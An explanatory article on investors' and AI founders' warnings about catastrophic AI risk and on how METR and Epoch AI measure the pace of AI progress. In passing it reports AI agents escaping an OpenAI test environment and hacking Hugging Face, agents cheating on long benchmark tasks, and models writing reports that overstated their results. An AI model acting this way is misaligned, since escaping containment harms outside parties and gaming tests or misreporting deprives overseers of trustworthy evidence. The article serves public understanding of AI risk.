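# Why fast AI progress worries even AI's investors, and what their warnings are worth as evidence

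## Which investors have warned about AI, and what they own

In an investor warning, someone with a large financial stake in artificial intelligence says publicly that the technology may cause catastrophic harm, up to the death of most or all people. Elon Musk gave one in October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Such warnings have become common since 2023, and they come from hedge fund managers who own AI shares, philanthropists who invested in AI companies before those companies had products, and founders who run AI companies. Most of these people have kept their investments, though many say they are worried because AI is becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it.

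### What Paul Tudor Jones heard

The best-known outside investor to warn about AI is Paul Tudor Jones, who made his name by predicting the 1987 stock market crash. He founded Tudor Investment Corp., a $16 billion hedge fund according to Bloomberg Law's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025). On 6 May 2025 he described on CNBC's *Squawk Box* a technology conference he had recently attended, where four developers of leading AI models spoke on a panel. At a later session, attendees had to take sides on the proposition that AI has a 10% chance of killing half of humanity within 20 years. Jones said all four developers argued for it, according to Axios's *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025).

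In the widely repeated version of Paul Tudor Jones's account, AI's own builders put the odds at 10%. In the unofficial transcript that Hedge Fund Alpha published as *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*, he adds that "the vast majority of the room moved to disagree side". He does not explain why they disagreed. Someone who thought the chance was 3% and someone who thought it was 40% could both have disagreed, so the vote is no evidence that the room thought the danger negligible. It does show that four developers failed to persuade an audience that had come to hear about AI. The developers were also arguing for a proposition at a conference session, which is not quite the same as giving their own estimates. Jones was vague about how the deaths would happen. He mentioned "biohacking" and "weapons", and Axios got no immediate reply when it asked for more detail.

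Seven weeks later Jones wrote about the episode for *Time*. *I've Spent My Life Measuring Risk* (2025) still includes the four developers, but it says only that they "agreed with the hypothesis" and leaves out the room's disagreement. He has since told the story again in a long podcast interview about his career, in which he called AI the most underpriced risk on the table, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones on Why AI Is the Most Underpriced Risk*. In Podcast Digest's summary, *Legendary Trader Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Bubbles and Buffett*, the developers come from four top laboratories, one from each, and agree that the world will do something about safety only once 50 to 100 million people have died. All the versions rest on one listener's memory of a closed meeting, but in each of them people who build the models talked about mass death as a real possibility.

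Jones is open about this dependence. "I'm not a tech expert," he said on CNBC, and he presented himself as a manager of risk who was passing on what the experts had told him. For somebody in that trade the 10% hardly needs to be exact. Half of humanity is about four billion people, and a 10% chance of losing them is equivalent, as an average, to 400 million deaths; at 1% it would still be 40 million. The *Time* essay adds a thought from his own field. Every major financial disaster he had seen, he wrote, happened because someone "sold optionality on something they did not fully understand". To sell an option is to take a small, certain payment now in return for a liability that may turn out to be enormous. Jones thought that Congress was about to do the same with a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. (The Senate struck the ban out on 1 July 2025, six days after his essay appeared.)

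Jones's one quantitative claim about pace is much weaker. He told CNBC that models improve in efficiency and performance by between 25% and 500% every three or four quarters. At 25% every four quarters, performance doubles in a little over three years. At 500% every three quarters, it grows sixfold in that time and doubles in about three and a half months. Over two years, the slower rate produces a 56% improvement and the faster one more than a hundredfold. Jones also named no measure of performance, so nobody can check which end of the range is closer to the truth. He called the growth "a vertical lift", and his numbers are best taken as an attentive outsider's impression in the spring of 2025.

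His comparison with earlier rule-making is easier to defend. He said large language models had been in public use for 30 months without a regulator, whereas the wartime generation set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 18 months. He expected "artificial superintelligence", systems smarter than any human, within the next four years. So pace was part of his case from the beginning, and he was disturbed that government was moving so much more slowly than the technology. His demands in *Time* were practical: drop the ban on state laws, require watermarks on AI-generated content, set up a commission on sharing the gains in productivity, and open talks with China on common safety rules. When asked, in effect, whether the race with China excused the hurry, he put the odds of a threat to humanity at 5% from China and 95% from everyone else.

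Jones was more alarmed a year later. On 7 May 2026, again on CNBC, he called AI the "greatest challenge that has ever faced humanity", said the United States was late in regulating it, and mentioned that he had been buying more AI exposure. Aesop Academy (2026) reports these remarks, and AllMind's summary, *Paul Tudor Jones says U.S. is late to regulating AI*, also reports the purchases. He has not said publicly which AI stocks he holds, according to *Paul Tudor Jones Warns of a 'Breathtaking' Market Crash* in IBTimes UK. Large US fund managers must file a list of their shareholdings every quarter, but the list covers a whole firm of traders, leaves out short positions and may be filed up to 45 days after the quarter ends, so it would be weak evidence of what Jones himself is betting on. We have only his word that he holds AI investments, and he hasn't disclosed how much they are worth.

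### Terms behind the worry

Jones spoke loosely of "models" and "safety", words that AI developers use more narrowly. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far; Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI compete to build them. Safety work is the research, testing, security and rule-making meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

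A failure of alignment in the summer of 2026 strongly influenced the warnings of that autumn. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI had wanted the agents to do well on a test, and nobody had asked them to attack anything like Hugging Face.

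Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If they do it well, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. For people who worry about the pace of AI progress, this is the development that matters most.

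### Catastrophe, bubbles, jobs and obsolete companies

Jones has issued at least three different warnings about AI, and only one of them concerns catastrophe. He often gives them within the same half hour, so it is easy to mistake one for another when citing them.

In October 2025 Jones told CNBC that the market "feels exactly like 1999" and could be "so much more potentially explosive". *Hedge fund billionaire says 2025 is 'so much more potentially explosive'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) shows that he was talking about share prices rather than the technology itself. The Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates, the US government was running a deficit of 6% where in 1999 it had run a surplus, and AI companies were financing one another's data centres in a way that made Jones nervous. He denied predicting a crash. He advised investors to buy as though it were October 1999, when technology shares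 still had months of spectacular gains ahead of them, but to be ready to move quickly afterwards because the end would be very bad.

Jones made the comparison again in a May 2026 interview that also covered AI's dangers and regulation, according to Squawk Pod's notes to *Paul Tudor Jones with an AI Outlook 5/7/26* (2026). *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code* (Jain, 2026) reports that this time he said the AI rally was "50 or 60%" of the way through, with another year or two to run. IBTimes UK instead reported that the rally had 50 to 60% further to rise, which is a different forecast and shows how much Jones's statements can change when they are reported.

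Investors can protect themselves against some of the dangers they warn about, but not all. Someone who fears a bubble can sell before it bursts. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, has gone further and bought options that rise in value when AI shares fall. No such trade exists against the end of civilisation. Jones made this point in May 2025, when he told an interviewer that "markets are irrelevant with regard to this particular topic." He was willing to forecast share prices a few minutes before and after, when the conversation was about other topics.

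The two fears also depend on different assumptions about the technology. A bubble bursts when AI earns less than investors had hoped, or earns it later. A catastrophe of the kind Jones heard about requires AI that works extremely well. A crash in AI shares might even delay such a catastrophe, since it would cut off money for the next round of training. It is still consistent to hold both fears. The internet went on to change the world after the Nasdaq index lost about 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

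Job losses come closer to catastrophe, and Jones warns about both. On 11 June 2025 he told Bloomberg TV that AI-driven unemployment could deepen social division. His *Time* essay two weeks later is also mostly about job losses. It opens with an unemployment rate of 5.8% among recent American graduates, followed by Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 or 20% within one to five years. In Jones's worst case, states and cities go bankrupt and the bond market collapses. This would be terrible, but governments could still respond with taxes, benefits and a different division of the profits, which is what he wants his commission to work on. He discusses what he calls "the most dangerous aspect", the killing of people on a vast scale, only in the last third of the essay.

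The fear of obsolescence is further away, though a reader who knows Jones could mistake it for a fear of losing control of AI. In April 2026 Lexi Novitske, a partner at the Africa-focused investment firm Norrsken22, published *I'm a VC who bets on AI* in *Fortune*. She wrote that she lay awake worrying that AI would succeed so completely that it made the business models of the AI companies she backs irrelevant, not that those companies would fail. Her essay then turned to software. People can now use AI to build in weeks an application that used to take years, and large technology firms bundle for free what a start-up hopes to sell. Software shares had lost more than $1 trillion in value since the start of the year.

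Her fears are financial, since she can address all of them by changing her portfolio. She looks for companies that have their customers' trust, are part of the systems through which money moves, and collect data that nobody else has. She also spreads her investments within a sector and sees openings in African markets that the big AI firms ignore. Her essay about venture capital is intelligent, but it doesn't support the claim that investors fear for human survival.

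### The speakers and their stakes

Excluding the other kinds of warning leaves a smaller group of people. They differ in what they own, how they acquired it, and whether they could give it up.

| Speaker | Stake in AI | Warnings of catastrophe | Probability stated | Pace as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Tudor Jones | AI shares; names and amounts unknown | May and June 2025, May 2026 | 10% that half of humanity dies within 20 years, relayed from developers | Yes |
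| Greg Jensen | Backer of Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | None | Partly |
| Jaan Tallinn | Early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic | March and May 2023 | A floor of 1%, relayed from laboratory staff | Yes |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor in Anthropic | May 2023 | None | No |
| Ian Hogarth | Anthropic and many start-ups, until mid-2023 | April 2023 | None | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Largest shareholder of SpaceX, which owns xAI | 2014, March 2023, February 2025, September 2026 | 20% that AI annihilates humanity | Yes, in 2023 and 2026 |
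| Dario Amodei | Founder's shares in Anthropic | January and September 2026, among others | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Yes |
| Sam Altman | No direct shares in OpenAI as of late 2025 | 2015, May 2023, September 2026 | None | Yes, in 2026 |

Like Jones, Greg Jensen is an outside investor who has warned about AI. He is a chief investment officer at Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, and has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg that AI could wipe out humanity. *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (McIntyre, 2026) reports his argument that if people can create an intelligence smarter than themselves, and it pursues its own goals, "the rest follows logically". Alignment research aims to keep AI systems from pursuing goals of their own, so Jensen is describing what happens if that research fails, without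 saying how likely failure is. His conclusion also doesn't strictly follow, because a smarter being with its own goals would still need the means to act on them, and people would have to be in its way. Jensen allowed that the people who had created such a process might be able to stop it. He compared the present moment to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and thought that government might have to slow development down to get guardrails in place. He added that Bridgewater is investing hugely in AI.

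Neither man runs an AI company or is known to have a say in how one trains its models. Both owned their shares before they publicly expressed fear about AI, though they may have felt it earlier.

Jaan Tallinn's concern about AI came before his investments in it. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, was funding research on risks to humanity's survival well before AI was a profitable business. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He has defended such investments as a way of having some influence on the builders. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the open letter of March 2023, which he signed. It asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter objected to the pace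 of development, describing an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their makers could understand. That spring Tallinn also said that he had met nobody working in the laboratories who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" with a next-generation model at less than 1%. Like Jones's 10%, this figure reflects other people's views rather than his own estimate, and it is a minimum.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined the same Anthropic round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have pledged to give away most of their fortune, and their foundation has for years been among the largest funders of AI safety research. His clearest public warning is his signature on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tallinn, Amodei and Altman also signed. The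 statement gives no probability and doesn't mention speed, so his signature shows that he takes the risk seriously, but not whether he attributes it to the pace of AI progress.

In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British investor who had put money into more than 50 AI start-ups. He disclosed that he owned shares in Anthropic, and argued that a handful of companies were racing toward superhuman systems with little oversight and very few people working on alignment. Two months later the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large general-purpose models, the part of his stake that mattered most, but kept his ties to venture capital. His essay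 is dated, since any phone can now outdo the models he wrote about, but it warned about the pace of AI three years before the heads of the leading laboratories did so together.

The founders have the most to lose from a slowdown and have made some of the starkest statements. Musk's record is the longest and the hardest to interpret. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, a year after his warning at MIT, and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he both signed the pause letter and incorporated xAI, which he merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was only a 20% chance of annihilation. Jones repeated Musk's figure in his own warning, on CNBC and in *Time*, alongside the developers' 10%.

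Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic with colleagues who also wanted more weight on safety. *Forbes* estimated in 2025 that each of the company's seven co-founders held about 2% of it, a stake worth billions of dollars at recent valuations. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026 Amodei posted an essay of nearly 20,000 words on the catastrophic risks of powerful AI, which The Irish Times reported in *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). He wrote that humanity was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Another of his essays, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. By Wheatley's account, Amodei had asked his industry to slow down before September 2026, but his biggest rivals did not back him until that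 month.

Unlike the others, Altman hardly counts as an investor in the company he runs, at least on the public record. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none in the October 2025 restructuring, which turned its commercial arm into a more conventional company with ordinary shares. He has had a small indirect interest through an investment fund, and he owns large stakes in other businesses that would benefit from an AI boom, including the fusion developer Helion. His position could change. Lawyers were working on a stock market listing for OpenAI in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), and a US prospectus has to disclose what the chief executive owns. Until then, Altman's stake is more accurately described as his job, his reputation and his other companies. His warnings go back to a February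 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Averaging the probabilities in the table would be a mistake, because they refer to different outcomes. Jones's developers were talking about the death of half of humanity within 20 years. Musk meant the end of all humanity and gave no date. Amodei's 25%, which he gave at a conference in September 2025, covers anything going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that nearly everyone survives. All the figures are far above the risk any engineer would accept for a bridge or an aeroplane.

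### September to November 2026

These warnings came one at a time until the late summer of 2026, when several arrived within five days, partly because OpenAI's agents had escaped. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced similar incidents about a week apart, and that both companies had paused some of their tests.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic making models more capable through pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon also claimed that executives soften their language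 for the press and that he heard the same people "express fear privately", a remark Axios quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon was not an investor, but his finances immediately became part of the story. Anthropic staff must stay for six months before their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he had just accused of gambling with people's lives.

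Researchers had left AI companies with similar messages before. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Speaking for himself, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic was doing all it could to prevent this. His estimate is worse than the proposition that had divided Jones's conference sixteen months earlier, since it has everyone dead instead of half, in 10 years instead of 20, with a probability at least as high.

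On 10 September, Semafor noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and published a satirical list of risk factors, the section of a prospectus where a company discloses what could go wrong for buyers. The first item was that the products might bring down civilisation. No company has filed those words. McIntyre's report of Jensen's interview came out the next morning.

Amodei's essay followed within a day or so. He wrote that AI companies had to make their models more capable at a slower rate, citing recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. His plan does not ask anyone to stop, and it has three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try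 to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the slowdown itself comes in the later steps. Those depend on competitors, and also on governments, because companies that agree to hold back may run into competition law. Anthropic's own commitment to let others check its conduct is useful, but the company has not promised to train its next model more slowly.

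Musk replied within hours that he agreed. On 12 September Altman wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and that the company would take in evaluators on similar terms. Musk's reply included no commitment. Wheatley called the exchange a rare moment of public agreement between three fierce competitors. Four days after Coxon's post, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all said that frontier AI was moving too fast.

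The promise about evaluators is the part outsiders have since been able to check. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other organisations. All four also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

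## How fast AI capabilities are growing, and whether the growth is exponential

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed that frontier AI was moving too fast. To judge that claim, outsiders need a measure of speed, and the one people quote most often comes from METR, the nonprofit whose staff Anthropic let in as evaluators. METR's chart tracks how long a task AI models can complete, and people who cite it usually say that AI is improving exponentially. In conversation the word means little more than "very quickly", but it also has an exact mathematical meaning that can be checked against measurements.

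### Linear, exponential and faster

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, if AI systems can complete one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks a year from now, then the year after that they would complete three-hour tasks under linear growth, four-hour tasks under exponential growth, and perhaps six-hour tasks under faster-than-exponential growth.

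| Year | Linear (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Faster than exponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |

The columns are indistinguishable after one year, and after two they still differ by no more than measurement error. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. With the same relative error, a measurement of four hours would have an interval from about two hours to nine, which includes the three and six hours in the other columns. The third year's measurement would begin to separate the columns, though the curves proposed for real data usually differ by less than these do.

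Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential curve. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and without slowing in the data, a tiny change in the measurements would enormously change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

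### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, is hard to translate into what the model could do in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) therefore proposed measuring AI ability in units of human working time.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, as they complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. A program scores each attempt. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR's reviewers check the runs for cheating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, with about four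 human attempts at a typical one. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

For each model METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. If p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the number of minutes a person needs, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the model's ability and β is how sharply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. A model with α = 4.8 and β = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 2⁸ minutes, a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon would be only about 52 minutes, but headlines nearly always give the 50% figure.

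A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because an employee who already knew the project would often be quicker.

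### From four minutes to a working week

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated its older results on a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, compared with 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. The next Claude Opus model had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake.

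The most recent update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 20 November 2026), reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is close to the top of the very wide range Jones gave on CNBC.

METR has published several doubling times, and they imply very different rates of growth.

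| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023, original tasks | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023, enlarged set | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The second and third rows cover the same years, and METR attributes most of the difference between them to the change of tasks, which lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for some newer ones. The period covered also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but that chart showed about seven.

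We can roughly check the doubling time without fitting a curve. Going from 3.5 minutes to 40 hours takes about nine and a half doublings. At most 44 months passed between GPT-4's release and the November update, so the average doubling took less than five months. The long-run average of seven months is therefore out of date, though it is unclear whether the present figure is three months or four and a half.

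### When models outgrow the tasks

The measurements are least certain for the newest models, at the top of the chart. The enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves nearly every task, the set can't be used to tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore added far longer tasks in the November update, and they acknowledge that models are becoming harder to measure.

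Cheating also inflates results on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers who checked passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the measurements of how long tasks take humans might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction is possible.

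The rate of growth is much more secure than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never shifted by more than 10%. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is halved and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, METR might have found stronger professionals for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

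Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress just after GPT-4 was therefore less impressive than it looked. But this can't explain the later growth, which came in the range where longer tasks are harder. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

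### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't rely on timing people at tasks. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical model that estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. A model earns a high score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models fail it. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

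Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, a rise of roughly 18 points a year. By late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

The scale has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that a model with 150 points is twice as capable as one with 75. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. In statistical models of this type, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor, so a steady rise on the index is exponential growth in the odds. Likewise, in METR's formula, the time horizon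 doubles at regular intervals if α rises steadily. Two teams can therefore agree on what happened even if one plots a straight line and the other an exponential.

The index can reveal a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. On three measures, including ECI and METR's horizons, progress had sped up. Two straight lines fitted best, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress among reasoning models was two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards continuously also fitted well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate.

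The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of older results to compare. According to Lewis, ECI and METR may agree because benchmark designers choose their tests with current models in mind, which could distort both measures in the same way. If so, the two would not count as independent evidence.

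### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A steeper trend line doesn't show why AI capabilities are growing faster. AI companies have been buying more chips as well as handing more research to their models, and only the second would be recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed attempt to separate the two is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current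 acceleration. Taken at face value, these figures imply that without the extra help from AI, Anthropic's scores would be rising about 1.2 times as fast as they did before October 2025.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can therefore check only the public evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement for the rest.

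The shape of the curve is also disputed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches it well. Even on that reading, Anthropic has sped up more than some specialists expected. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

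Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks. It also said that people still chose which ideas to pursue.

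The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

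These two statements can both be true. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. The models might also have become useful after the period the October report covered. On whether Google is accelerating, the October report is better evidence because it is based on an index, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number.

Epoch AI tested research ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human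 method, so their scores are poor evidence of invention. A system that fails this test could still speed up a laboratory considerably by writing code and running other people's experiments, but it couldn't yet replace the people who come up with the ideas.

### Tasks a computer can check

Nearly all the measurements so far share a weakness. METR's main tasks, most of Epoch's benchmarks and Anthropic's index consist largely of problems whose answers a program can check. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best where scoring is automatic, so AI is easiest to improve on the same tasks where it is easiest to measure.

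Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they doubt that a benchmark trend can show how soon AI will manage work whose goal is unclear or whose success takes years to judge.

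Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI's records of its own work from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The 50% time horizon for that research would be somewhere near two to four hours, less than a tenth of the working week METR found for GPT-6 Astra.

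The gap is even wider at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, for the same models, the trend implies horizons 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. In another comparison, the trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

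That startling number may partly reflect the tasks rather than the models. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible, because a file is missing or the instructions contradict one another, no model can reach 80%. Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence, as it would be if it showed faster growth.

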